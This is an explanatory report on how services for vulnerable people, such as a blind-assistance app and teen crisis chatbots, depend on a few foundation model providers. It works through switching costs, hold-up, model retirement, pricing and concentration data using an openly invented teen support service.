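# How services for vulnerable people depend on a few AI model providers

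## What these services are and whom they rely on

Many services for children, disabled people and people in distress now use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret what a user writes, says or photographs, and to compose the reply. Few of them could afford to train a leading foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many different products can run, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The services pay to use another company's model instead. A model provider is a company that trains or hosts a foundation model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A downstream service is a product or public service that runs on a provider's model.

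Some downstream services have vulnerable users, meaning people for whom a wrong answer or a lost service can do unusual harm. Blind people can photograph the contents of a fridge and get a description from Be My Eyes, a Danish app that adopted OpenAI's GPT-4 model in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. Small children hold spoken conversations with toys such as the teddy bear Kumma. SARHAchat, a sexual and reproductive health assistant from the University of North Carolina (UNC), asks about a user's preferences and medical history and then recommends a contraceptive. *SARHAchat* (2025) lists GPT-4 as the underlying model. More than 19 million American women live where reproductive health services are scarce or absent, and some turn to general chatbots that can give unsafe guidance, according to UNC's *Trust SARHAchat with your reproductive health questions* (2026). Over 100,000 pupils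 in 19 American states have access through their schools to Alongside, an emotional support chatbot that teaches coping skills.

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill someone. An image description that does not mention a step can cause such harm, as can a contraceptive recommendation that ignores a medical condition. In emotional support, the worst error is often an omission, such as failing to register that a teenager has disclosed suicidal thoughts. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), working with a Stanford psychiatry lab, staged crises in Alongside and Sonar, two apps that schools provide. In both cases, a person phoned the test account's guardian and alerted the school within 15 minutes. But Alongside also labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". Common Sense Media rated the two school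 apps far safer than Wysa, a consumer app with over 6 million users, and attributed the difference to the people behind the software rather than to better technology. Users' safety therefore depends only partly on the model, and may depend more on the service's own staff.

### An invented service for worked examples

The worked examples use an invented text support service for teenagers, with invented figures. The service handles 10,000 conversations a month, of which 200 show signs of crisis, and pays its only model provider £40,000 a year. That comes to 120,000 conversations a year at about 33 pence each, and six or seven crisis conversations on an average day.

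### The path of one message

Suppose a teenager writes to this service that they have not slept for three nights and cannot see the point of anything. Before sending the message to the model, the app puts the service's standing instructions (keep the language simple, ask directly about suicide, offer a human counsellor) in front and adds the earlier messages, because the model needs the whole conversation each time. The service writes these instructions and can rewrite them in an afternoon.

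The service can also filter what goes into the model and what comes out. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen et al., 2025) describes the system Alongside used in early 2024. The company's own monitor screened everything students typed for signs of self-harm, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, abuse or harassment. When the monitor detected a possible risk, the chatbot asked the student to confirm it. Students who confirmed answered questions about severity, got a crisis line number and worked through a safety plan, while school staff received an email and a text message. If a student said it was a false alarm, a member of Alongside's clinical team read the chat within 24 hours. Much of the conversation followed fixed rules, and the generative model supplied sympathetic sentences. A change of model can do less harm to a service designed this way than to one that lets the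 model conduct the whole conversation.

Smaller services may not have their own monitor. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers developers a free moderation tool and advises them to test with hostile inputs, to have people review answers where the stakes are high, and to consider returning pre-approved answers instead of newly written ones. OpenAI has also published safety policies for teenage users that developers can apply in their own products. A service that uses the moderation tool with an OpenAI model gets both its filter and its model from the same supplier, which is a drawback if it is worried about dependence.

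A request from the app may pass through a gateway, which is software or a company that forwards a service's requests to one of several models. The gateway's operator can change which models it offers, and if the gateway fails, requests stop even if every model is working. With Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a service can also attach a code for each end user, so that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta can act against one person without cutting off all the service's traffic.

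The service's software sends the request to the provider's model through an API (application programming interface) and gets the answer back the same way. At that point, the provider has most of the control. OpenAI publishes more than enough for most outsiders to see how this works, so its rules serve as the example here.

The model provider's rules can override a service's standing instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking in which OpenAI's rules come above the developer's instructions, and the developer's generally come above the user's. A service can change defaults such as tone, depth and format, but it cannot override the hard rules, which cover such things as physical harm and illegality. OpenAI adds further safeguards for users under 18. It concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document prescribes, so a service has to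 test what the model does as well as read what it should do.

**Filters.** Providers run their own checks in addition to any the service has installed. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can delay a reply while it examines the request, or stop the reply. For a clear violation, it can block the individual user's identifying code, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. If a customer's traffic repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, ends the whole organisation's access to the model. These blocks currently target suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a teenager describing sleepless nights should not trigger them, but OpenAI reserves the right to change the criteria.

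Each request names a particular model version, and the provider decides how long that version stays available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, but as little as two weeks for some preview models, and it may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. After the shutdown date, ordinary requests to the old version fail. This permanent withdrawal, called model retirement, also removes any fine-tuned copy, which is a version that a customer has trained further on its own examples. OpenAI has closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027.

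**Price.** Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. OpenAI lists its GPT-6.2 Sol model at $2 per million tokens sent to it and $10 per million tokens it writes. The invented service's bill could arise like this:

- The app calls the model 40 times in a conversation, each time sending 4,500 tokens and receiving 200.
- The 180,000 tokens sent cost 36 cents, and the 8,000 received cost 8 cents.
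- At 44 cents a conversation, 120,000 conversations cost $52,800, or £40,000 if a pound buys $1.32.

About four fifths of the money goes on text that the app sends, most of it repeated from one call to the next. OpenAI offers a large discount on repeated text, which this sum does not include. It also charges 10% extra to process data within a chosen region, or about £4,000 a year for the invented service. OpenAI sets both the discount and the extra charge. In July 2026 it cut the price of one model by about 80% and of another by 20%, and left the price of its most powerful model unchanged, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported. It was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. But its fastest service for GPT-6.2 is due to double in price in March 2027.

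The provider's usage policies govern what customers may do with the API. A service with well-written instructions and good filters can still violate those policies.

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent computing capacity to model developers, who use it to run their models, and companies such as Nvidia supply the chips. The cloud company determines whether that capacity is available, and a fault in its systems can make a model unavailable even when the model itself works. Some companies, such as Google, both train models and run a cloud service.

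The reply then travels back by the same route, and the app can check it before the teenager sees it. If no reply comes, the service decides what appears on the screen, such as an error message or a response from a fallback (a second model, a script or a human that takes over when the first model fails).

A service can shorten this route by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run within the terms of its licence. If the service runs the model on its own computers, it chooses the version and keeps it as long as it likes, but it also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. If it pays another company to host the model, it relies on a provider again, though other companies may offer the identical model.

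### The AI supply chain

Researchers call this arrangement an AI supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, treat it as a network of organisations, with arrows running from suppliers to customers. An organisation is upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is downstream. They used software to search public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found about 9,700 organisations. The search began from 36 model providers, and coverage is most complete around the large ones. The map leaves out private deals and may miss small customers, such as a company that makes an app for disabled children.

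*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the division of labour as a sign of a healthy industry, because it lowers costs and lets organisations specialise. In one of the paper's examples, a healthcare app summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, the app's developer adapts it, and two hospitals contribute data. None of the four could easily have made the app alone, and none fully controls it.

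Hopkins and colleagues define this loss of control precisely, using a network whose points are models and datasets. In this network, *v* is the service's own component, and *h* is the process by which the service makes *v* from what its suppliers provide. For a service that uses an API, one can think of *h* as its instructions, filters and any extra training. The service can choose *h* only from a limited set of options, *H*. Control over *v* is "dispersed" when suppliers within a given number of steps upstream could make a change after which no choice from *H* would restore *v*'s previous behavior.

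The condition is easy to meet, since it requires only that one such change be possible. If a new model version misses a slang term for self-harm, a service might be able to fix the problem by adding a line to the instructions, but that might not work if the new version judges risk differently across thousands of phrasings. Experiments would be needed to show how often updates cause the second kind of problem.

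### What dependence can affect

Bargaining power is a service's ability to get better prices or terms from its provider, or to refuse worse ones. Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) warned in *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* that a few dominant providers could reduce their customers' profits, favour some customers over others, or launch competing products. They could also push legal liability onto customers through non-negotiable terms. The warning applied only if the upstream market became concentrated, and the price cuts of 2026 show that competition can help customers. Still, a service that spends £40,000 a year is unlikely to get a custom contract. If the price rose by a quarter, it would have to find another £10,000 or pay the switching cost, which is everything a service must spend to move to another model or provider, including testing.

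Continuity means the service keeps running when the provider has a fault, retires a model or closes an account. Vulnerable users can also lose a service for other reasons. Two emotional support apps, Earkick and Youper, with more than 3 million reported users between them, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 while Common Sense Media was testing them. Users got no warning and no referral to other care. Nobody has publicly explained why the apps disappeared, so the case is not evidence against model providers, but it shows how little protects users of such an app from losing it suddenly. In the invented service, a day without the model would interrupt about 330 conversations, six or seven of them with a teenager in crisis.

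Safety choices are decisions about which subjects the model may discuss with a service's own users, how frankly, and when a person should step in. A provider writes rules for a very broad public, whereas a counselling service knows its teenagers and may want franker talk about self-harm than the provider allows, or stricter limits than the model reliably follows. The provider's restrictions can also protect users. If a toy company gave little thought to its instructions, children would be safer with a model that had firm rules of its own. But a careful service gets the same rules as a careless one, and the provider can change them for both.

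## What economic theory predicts about dependence on a supplier

Economists worked out most of the theory of dependence on a supplier before foundation models existed, using examples such as bank accounts, printer ink and coal mines. Applying it to services for vulnerable people takes some extra assumptions, which this report illustrates with the invented support service for teenagers. The theory starts with the cost of leaving a supplier.

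### The cost of leaving

A buyer faces switching costs when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one (Klemperer, 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*). Examples include the paperwork of changing banks and the time spent learning new software. For the support service, most of the cost would probably be testing. Staff would have to rewrite the instructions for the new model, repeat the simulated crises and have clinicians read the model's answers. Suppose this work costs £60,000.

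A service that switches provider pays a one-off cost, S, and saves the difference between the two yearly bills for each of the T years it plans ahead. Switching therefore saves money only if that yearly difference is more than S/T. If S is £60,000 and T is three years, S/T is £20,000 a year, half the service's present bill. If a rival offers an equally good model for £40,000 a year, the present provider can charge up to £60,000 a year before the service gains by leaving, because at that price staying and switching both cost £180,000 over three years.

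The planning period matters as much as the switching cost. A charity with a one-year grant cannot count on savings in later years, so it would stay with its supplier even if the bill were £60,000 above a rival's. A company that plans five years ahead would switch for a difference of £12,000 a year. Size matters too, because testing costs much the same however many teenagers use the service. A service ten times as large, with a £400,000 bill and a switching cost of perhaps £100,000, would switch for a difference of about £33,000 a year, or 8% of its bill. The theory therefore predicts that small services with short-term funding will be the most dependent.

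Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, model how sellers respond to switching costs. In their simplest model, two identical sellers compete for one buyer over two periods, and neither can commit to a future price. In the second period, the seller that won the first sale charges just under its rival's price plus the switching cost. Both sellers expect this profit, so they compete for it by selling below cost in the first period. If it costs *c₁* to serve the buyer in the first period and *c₂* in the second, and the switching cost is *s*, the prices are *c₁ − s* and *c₂ + s*. The buyer pays *c₁ + c₂* in total, the same as it would with no switching cost.

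This result can fail, as the invented service shows. Suppose it costs any provider £40,000 a year to serve, and it buys for one year and then for three more. In those last three years the provider could collect £180,000 instead of £120,000. Competition for the extra £60,000 would push the first year's price down to minus £20,000, meaning providers would have to pay the service to sign up. Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract customers who are worthless to the seller because they leave when the offer ends. Sellers may instead spend the expected profit on marketing, which doesn't benefit the buyer.

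Many AI providers also publish a single price list for old and new customers. Such a seller has to compromise between a high price, which earns more from customers who cannot easily leave, and a low price, which attracts new ones. In one version of the theory that Farrell and Klemperer describe, the price is lower when the market is growing faster. This fits the price cuts of July 2026, though competition from cheaper Chinese models is at least as good an explanation. The theory also suggests that prices may become less favourable to customers when growth slows. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs usually raise prices and profits, but in 2006 they knew of no convincing evidence about profits outside the laboratory.

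There is better evidence that switching costs exist. Farrell and Klemperer report that American federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing supplier, even after the economist Shane Greenstein allowed for other reasons. They also cite an estimate that changing banks cost Norwegian borrowers about 4% of the loan, and apparently more for small customers. The mainframes are the closer parallel to AI models, since an agency's programs and staff had to suit the machine.

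Farrell and Klemperer note that a seller can take advantage of a customer who cannot easily leave by lowering quality as well as by raising the price, and that fixing the price in a contract does not prevent lower quality if nobody can specify future quality. A support service could negotiate a three-year price and still find that the model had become worse at recognising a crisis.

### Gaps in the contract

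*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) starts from the observation that people have limited foresight, so all complex contracts are incomplete and cannot cover everything that might happen. These gaps do little harm when the product is standard, because the buyer can easily go to another supplier and the supplier can sell to someone else (Williamson, *Transaction-Cost Economics*, 1979). But when one side has made an investment that is worth less with any other partner, the other side can worsen the terms, which economists call hold-up.

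Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that an asset's owner decides what to do with it in situations the contract doesn't cover. They call this power the residual rights of control. One of their examples is a power station built beside a coal mine. Its boiler works badly with impure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in a contract. If the coal turns out to contain too much ash, the mine's owner decides whether to dig where it is cleaner. The support service might have a similar problem if a new model version avoids asking directly about suicide. The provider owns the model, so it decides whether to do anything about it.

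The two sides can still negotiate once they know what the problem is. Grossman and Hart assume that they split the gain from a new agreement equally, which is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each side gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds:

*u = d + ½(W − d − e)*

Here *u* is what the service ends up with, *d* is what it would have if talks failed, *e* is what the provider would have if talks failed, and *W* is the total value of an agreement to both.

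Suppose the support service's work over three years is worth £300,000 to its funders, before it pays for a model. Serving the support service costs any provider £120,000, so *W* is £180,000. If talks fail, the provider gets nothing from this customer. The service pays a rival £120,000 and spends £60,000 on moving, which leaves it with £120,000. An agreement therefore saves the £60,000 cost of moving. The service gets half of that saving, so it ends up with £150,000 and pays its provider £50,000 a year.

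If moving were free, the service would end up with £180,000 and pay £40,000 a year. So the £60,000 switching cost makes it £30,000 poorer, or 50p for every pound of that cost, even though it never moves. A provider that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would take the whole gain and charge £60,000 a year, the same ceiling as before.

The bargain also affects how much the service spends on safety beforehand. Suppose it could spend £8,000 adapting its safety checks to one provider's model, which would prevent £12,000 worth of errors over three years but be useless with any other model. The work adds £12,000 to *W* and nothing to *d*, so the service gets only £6,000 of the benefit, less than the work costs, and does not do it. If it spent the same £8,000 on test conversations that work with any model, *W* and *d* would both rise by £12,000 and it would keep the full benefit. The theory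 predicts that services will do too little safety work specific to one provider's model, and users would bear the resulting errors.

### When nobody bargains

Both calculations assume that the provider sets a price just for this customer. In practice, the provider does not know the customer's switching cost, and a customer this small pays the list price.

Paying the list price gives a small service some protection because other customers are free to move. A provider that raised the price by half would lose the large customers who would leave over an 8% rise. In the £12,000 example, a fixed list price also means that the provider cannot charge the service more for having improved its safety checks, so the service keeps the whole benefit for as long as the model is available. But if the provider retires the model after one year, the service loses money even though the price has not changed,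 because it has spent £8,000 and received only £4,000 worth of benefit.

A small service is therefore more likely to come under pressure from changes to terms, model retirements and usage rules than from higher prices. If most of a provider's customers make office software, a stricter filter on talk of self-harm does them no harm, so few will complain and some may welcome it. Williamson's theory emphasises opportunism, which he defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". But such a filter could damage a counselling service without any guile, because the provider may never have thought about counselling.

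Retiring a model also reduces the extra cost of switching providers, because a service has to carry out revalidation whenever its model changes, testing again to show that it is still safe for its users. Suppose revalidation costs £40,000 if the service stays with the same provider and £60,000 if it moves to another. Leaving then costs only £20,000 more than staying, so over three years the service would leave for a saving of about £6,700 a year. Without the retirement, it would need to save £20,000 a year. Frequent retirements are expensive for customers, but they also give them more chances to leave at the lower extra cost.

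Williamson describes three options when ordinary contracts fail: give up the transaction, bring the work in-house, or keep trading but add better ways to settle disputes, such as arbitration. A small service is unlikely to get an arbitration clause from a large AI company. Running an open-weight model is the closest it could come to bringing the work in-house.

### A game between a provider and a specialist

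The theories so far say little about how good the final product will be. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study this with a game between a generalist, which makes a general-purpose technology, and a specialist, which adapts it to one field. The game has three stages:

1. The generalist and the specialist agree how to share the revenue. The generalist will receive a fraction δ (delta), and the specialist the rest.
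2. The generalist pays to bring the technology up to some level of performance.
3. The specialist pays to improve it further for its own field, or leaves it alone.

In one illustration, the generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. The generalist gets 80% of the revenue, so if revenue is also 25, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, before each subtracts its own costs.

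The game is solved backwards, starting with the last stage. There, the specialist keeps improving the product until further work would cost more than it adds to the specialist's share. The generalist can predict this and chooses its own investment accordingly. A larger share for one gives it more reason to invest and gives the other less reason to.

This is why even a very powerful generalist may not want all the revenue. In a simple example, revenue equals performance. The generalist pays *x²*/90 for *x* points of general performance, and the specialist pays *y²*/180 for *y* extra points in its own field, half what the generalist would pay for the same gain. If the generalist takes all the revenue, the specialist adds nothing, performance reaches 45 and the generalist's profit is 22.5. If it takes two thirds, each contributes 30 points, performance reaches 60 and the generalist's profit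 is 30, the most it can make with any share. Laufer and colleagues compare this with Apple, which lets other companies write iPhone apps and takes part of the revenue.

They also allow for many specialists, each of which becomes a contributor, a free-rider or an abstainer. Two questions usually determine which. The first is whether the specialist would make money by selling the technology unchanged: (1 − δ)*r*(α₀) > φ(α₀), where α₀ is the performance the generalist has reached, *r* is revenue and φ is the specialist's cost. The second is whether a little extra work would earn the specialist more than it costs: (1 − δ)*r′*(α₀) > φ*′*(α₀), where the prime means the rate of change.

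| Profitable as it arrives? | Would a little extra work pay? | What the specialist does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes: improves it, then sells it |
| Yes | No | Free-rides: sells it unchanged |
| No | Yes | Contributes if enough work would make it profitable, and otherwise abstains |
| No | No | Abstains: stays out of the market |

Alongside, which has its own risk monitor and clinical team, looks like a contributor. A toy company that connects a general model to a speaker and writes a few lines of instructions is close to a free-rider.

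The game covers performance that buyers notice and pay for, which often excludes safety. Parents in a shop cannot tell how a toy will answer a rare, dangerous question. If extra safety work brings in no extra revenue, the answer to the second question is no, and a company that cares only about profit will free-ride. A charity that cares about the teenagers it serves will do more than the game predicts. Real services also pay by the token rather than sharing revenue, so the game is a better guide to incentives than to prices.

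### Who does the safety work

With the same numbers, a safety rule can move work from one company to the other. In this extension of the game, performance stands for safety, buyers pay for it, and the generalist's share stays at two thirds. Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 60.

Suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 54. Safety then falls to 54 from 60, its level before the law. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 54 whatever happens, so it can stop investing altogether and still collect 36, more than the 30 it made before. The specialist does all the work, at a cost of 16.2, and is left with 1.8, just enough to stay in business.

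If the law instead requires the generalist to reach 36, the specialist still adds its 30 points and the product reaches 66. The generalist's profit falls from 30 to 29.6.

The example exaggerates, because a generalist with thousands of customers would not abandon all its safety work over a rule for one kind of service, and a specialist with any bargaining power would demand a larger share. But small services have little bargaining power, and a mild rule that applies only to them could give their providers a reason to do less safety work.

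*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies regulation in a game with one provider and two competing downstream firms. The firms pay to train the provider's model further on their own data, then pay again to use it. Their investment improves quality in general, and the paper does not treat safety separately.

In this model, making the two downstream firms compete harder on price can hurt consumers, because lower prices give the firms less reason to invest in quality. Consumers benefit from such a policy only when computing or preparing the data is expensive. Computing subsidies help consumers only when those costs are low. Policies that make the firms compete on quality always help consumers, and they also raise the provider's profit and lower the downstream firms' profits.

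A rule requiring companies to publish safety tests of children's chatbots would probably be a policy of this last kind. Parents could compare products, so safety work would attract customers, and some free-riders would start contributing. If Qian and colleagues are right, though, the services would pay for the improvement and their provider would profit from it. A charity might find that harder to accept than a toy company would. Qian and colleagues also find that as computing becomes cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, while downstream firms may lose.

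### When a provider competes with its customers

A provider can also enter its customers' market, as Cen and colleagues warned. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) raises the same concern and adds that a provider could refuse a competitor access to its model. It notes that OpenAI let a few chosen partners build on GPT-4 before its release. It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that the company would not compete with its customers, which suggests that customers were worried that it would.

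Vipra and Korinek's main example of an earlier platform is Amazon, which takes commissions from independent sellers and also competes with them. They report that Amazon has been accused of using those sellers' data to outcompete them with its own brands, but the accusations don't establish how much the sellers lost.

Similar cases have occurred in older industries. Klemperer recounts that Gillette repeatedly changed its razors so that other manufacturers' blades would not fit, and that Kodak allegedly tried to stop independent firms from repairing its photocopiers. A repair firm took Kodak to court, and the US Supreme Court held that it was possible in principle to prove an illegal monopoly over repairs, according to Farrell and Klemperer. These cases show how the owner of a product can harm businesses that depend on it, but not how often this happens, and an AI provider's position differs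 in some ways.

Vipra and Korinek expect AI providers to find it harder than Amazon to replace their customers, because the customers keep much of the specialised data. A hospital has its treatment records, for example, and a counselling service has trained staff and agreements with schools as well as its data. A large AI company also seems to have little reason to take responsibility for 200 crisis conversations a month in a market where a typical customer spends £40,000 a year.

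Indirect competition seems more likely. A teenager who cannot sleep can type the same message into the provider's own general chatbot, even if the provider never decided to enter the counselling market. The provider may not offer what the support service does, such as a counsellor who can take over, but the service still loses users and perhaps some of its funding as a result.

### What restrains providers

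There is a good case that providers have less power than this suggests, partly because they compete. Vipra and Korinek expected only a few companies to make the most capable models, but they expected intense competition among models just behind them. A support service needs kind, reliable replies and has little use for advanced mathematics, so it may be able to choose one of these less capable models, though it would still have to test it.

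Grossman and Hart acknowledge that when two parties deal with each other repeatedly, reputation can help enforce promises that are not in the contract. An AI provider that treated one group of customers badly would frighten others away. Reputation works best as a restraint on conduct that everyone can see, such as a sudden price rise or a closed account. It works less well when few other customers will find out, as when a new version becomes slightly worse at understanding teenagers' slang for self-harm.

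A service can also protect itself by using several competing suppliers at the same time (multi-homing). Farrell and Klemperer distinguish between costs that a buyer pays at every switch and the cost of learning to use a new product, which it pays only once. Testing a second model is mostly a learning cost, so the service can then switch back and forth at little cost, at least until a provider retires the version it tested.

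But for the invented service, multi-homing is a poor defence against high prices alone. The service would spend £60,000 on testing the second model to avoid paying at most an extra £20,000 a year for three years, so it would break even at best. Under equal bargaining it would save only £30,000, leaving a net loss of £30,000. The second model would need to bring some other benefit to be worthwhile, such as keeping the service running when the first one fails. It would also help if four similar services could share the tests, since each would then pay £15,000.

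The last argument in providers' favour is that they can spread the cost of safety work across many customers. A provider that spends £5 million on making its model safer for teenagers, and has 1,000 youth services as customers, spends £5,000 per service. No service with a £40,000 model bill could do the same work alone. Vipra and Korinek add that companies in a very competitive market may rush out products and neglect safety research, so a few large providers might be safer than many small ones. But they also say that large profits could fund a faster race to build more powerful models, and that customers with nowhere else to go put less pressure on a provider to maintain quality. A mistake in the £5 million safety programme could also give all 1,000 youth services the same fault at the same time.

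## What market data show about concentration and switching

A provider's power over a service depends on how many alternatives the service has and how easily it could switch. Researchers have measured both, but mostly for large companies and software start-ups, so applying their results to a clinic or a helpline takes some guesswork.

### The most connected companies

In November 2026, Cen and colleagues published a supply chain map based on more than 13,000 public documents. After they merged duplicate names and removed organisations that rarely appeared, the map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. A link can be a sale, an investment, a partnership or some other relationship.

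Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links overall. They also have the most supply links, with 426 for Google, 331 for Microsoft, 311 for OpenAI, 275 for Nvidia and 236 for Anthropic. Chip makers and computing companies are furthest upstream, and American government bodies are among the furthest downstream.

Cen and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of every company's squared share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index value. The models part of the map has 1,204 companies, but its links are as concentrated as if 28 equal-sized companies held them all. For chips and computing, the equivalent is 18 companies out of 740.

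These shares are based on the number of links rather than revenue, so a small contract and a cloud deal worth billions can each count as one link. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their figures are mixed. The busiest tenth of companies gained share, yet the equivalent number of equal-sized companies also rose, which indicates lower concentration. The gap between the largest companies and the rest seems to have widened even as more companies gained a substantial share.

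The map also suggests where chokepoints might be. Cen and colleagues used software to sort the organisations into groups that deal mostly with each other, then counted each organisation's partners in other groups. Counting only links that involve models, OpenAI has 213 such partners, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. A failure at one of them could affect parts of the industry that otherwise have little contact. But the map does not record which customers have a replacement ready, so it cannot show how much damage a failure would do.

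The ranking's biggest weakness is its bias towards large providers. The search started from a set of names that included all five top-ranked companies, so it was bound to find many of their links. The searches were also in English and run from San Francisco. The individual links look more reliable than the ranking. Cen and colleagues checked 50 by hand and confirmed 45. Of the other five, four had sources they could not check and one had the wrong status.

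### Shares of spending

Investment firms' estimates of how much businesses spend with each provider differ. Menlo Ventures, cited in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), estimated that Anthropic received 40% of this spending in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. But a16z estimated OpenAI's share at about 56%. It surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies, who expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026 and Anthropic's and Google's to be 18% each, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

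The two estimates differ on which provider leads but imply similar concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index has a maximum of 10,000 when shares are written as percentages. Menlo's shares give about 2,840, equivalent to three and a half equal firms, and the officers' forecast gives about 3,500, or just under three.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which is like going from two equal firms to nearly five. The leader can also change quickly. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on transaction data from more than 70,000 businesses, found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the number of American business customers. The share of businesses using Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July.

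A health service that wants a model with a record in its field may have fewer choices than these totals suggest. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, and Microsoft's Azure cloud in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. On OpenRouter, the index for health-related requests was between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to two or three equal firms, and it was lower for all requests together. This may be because only a few models are good at answering health questions, or because customers copy one another.

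### Why falling prices may not reach a tested service

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, and Du reports a 600-fold fall in token prices using data from 2020 to 2026. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed during 2025 because they kept moving to better models. It stayed near $1 per million tokens sent and between $2 and $4 per million tokens received.

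Providers rarely cut the price of an existing closed model, one whose parameters they keep private. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and in a given week only 1.8% of closed-model prices changed. OpenAI's cuts in July 2026 were an exception. So a customer usually has to change models to benefit from falling prices.

Some companies can change models in an afternoon, but a hypothetical support service for teenagers would have to spend £40,000 on revalidation, as much as its yearly model bill, even if it stayed with the same provider. A new version at half the price would save it £20,000 a year, so it would need two years to recover the cost, and the provider might retire that version first.

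A bigger saving could justify switching. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. At that discount, the service would save £36,000 a year and recover a £60,000 switching cost in 20 months, if the cheaper model passed its tests.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond to price. When a company hosting a model charged 1% more, it handled about 1.1% fewer tokens a day. At that rate, a host that raised its price by 10% would lose only about a tenth of its traffic, which is a small response for an identical product. The estimate covers only open-weight models, which several companies can host at different prices, and OpenRouter's software sometimes chose the host for the customer. The estimate measures how readily customers change hosts while keeping the same model, so it is weak evidence of how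 readily they would change models.

### How often customers change models

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, focusing on three new releases. Customers adopted all three quickly, and use levelled off within a few weeks.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model took over much of the traffic of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no visible effect on rivals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users without an obvious fall in the use of any other model. Fradkin compared use before and after each release, so an unrelated event at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could have distorted the results.

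Fradkin also found that apps commonly sent requests to more than one model, a practice called multi-homing. Examples included the popular coding apps Cline and Roo Code and the chat and role-play apps SillyTavern and Shapes Inc.

But some customers were surprisingly loyal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more use than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost $3 per million tokens sent, against $1.25 for Gemini, and scored 60% on a coding test on which Gemini scored 73%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test missed, a stronger brand or a better fit with particular coding tools, though only the fit with tools is a switching cost.

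The larger study by Demirer and colleagues ran to December 2025, when the ten most popular models accounted for about 60% of use on OpenRouter. None of those ten had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Much of this turnover came from customers moving to a newer model from the same company. New models rarely take customers from a rival company, according to *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's summary of a 2026 workshop.

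Azure's firm-level records show that more than three quarters of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2023, compared with slightly more than half by mid-2025. Most of the firms using several models still sent over 90% of their traffic to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at that time came from OpenAI, so many of these firms were using several models from the same supplier. The additional models would not help them if that supplier closed their account.

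More recent figures suggest that using two suppliers has become normal. Ramp found that 52% of businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic now pay both, and it describes the costs of switching as minimal. But a company whose programmers use Claude and whose sales staff use ChatGPT would count as a customer of both, even if neither product could replace the other.

### Why a crisis service is different

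Programming recently accounted for nearly half of the tokens on OpenRouter, and role-play for about 15%. People who use a coding app can often choose the model themselves, so an app may use several models only because its users prefer different ones, even if its maker hasn't shown that the models are interchangeable.

Mistakes are also easier to notice and correct in coding and role-play apps than in services for vulnerable people. A programmer can run the code, see it fail and go back to the old model a minute later, and a role-play user who dislikes a reply can ask for another. But if a model overlooks a teenager's disclosure of suicidal thoughts, the teenager may stop writing, and the service may never find out why.

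Dangerous errors are also rare, so measuring them takes a long time. Suppose the support service's current model misses 1% of crisis disclosures and a new one would miss 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the service would need about 2,300 crisis conversations with each model. It has 200 a month, so testing the new model on real users would take nearly a year and would expose them to the risk being measured. Staged conversations are quicker but take up clinicians' time.

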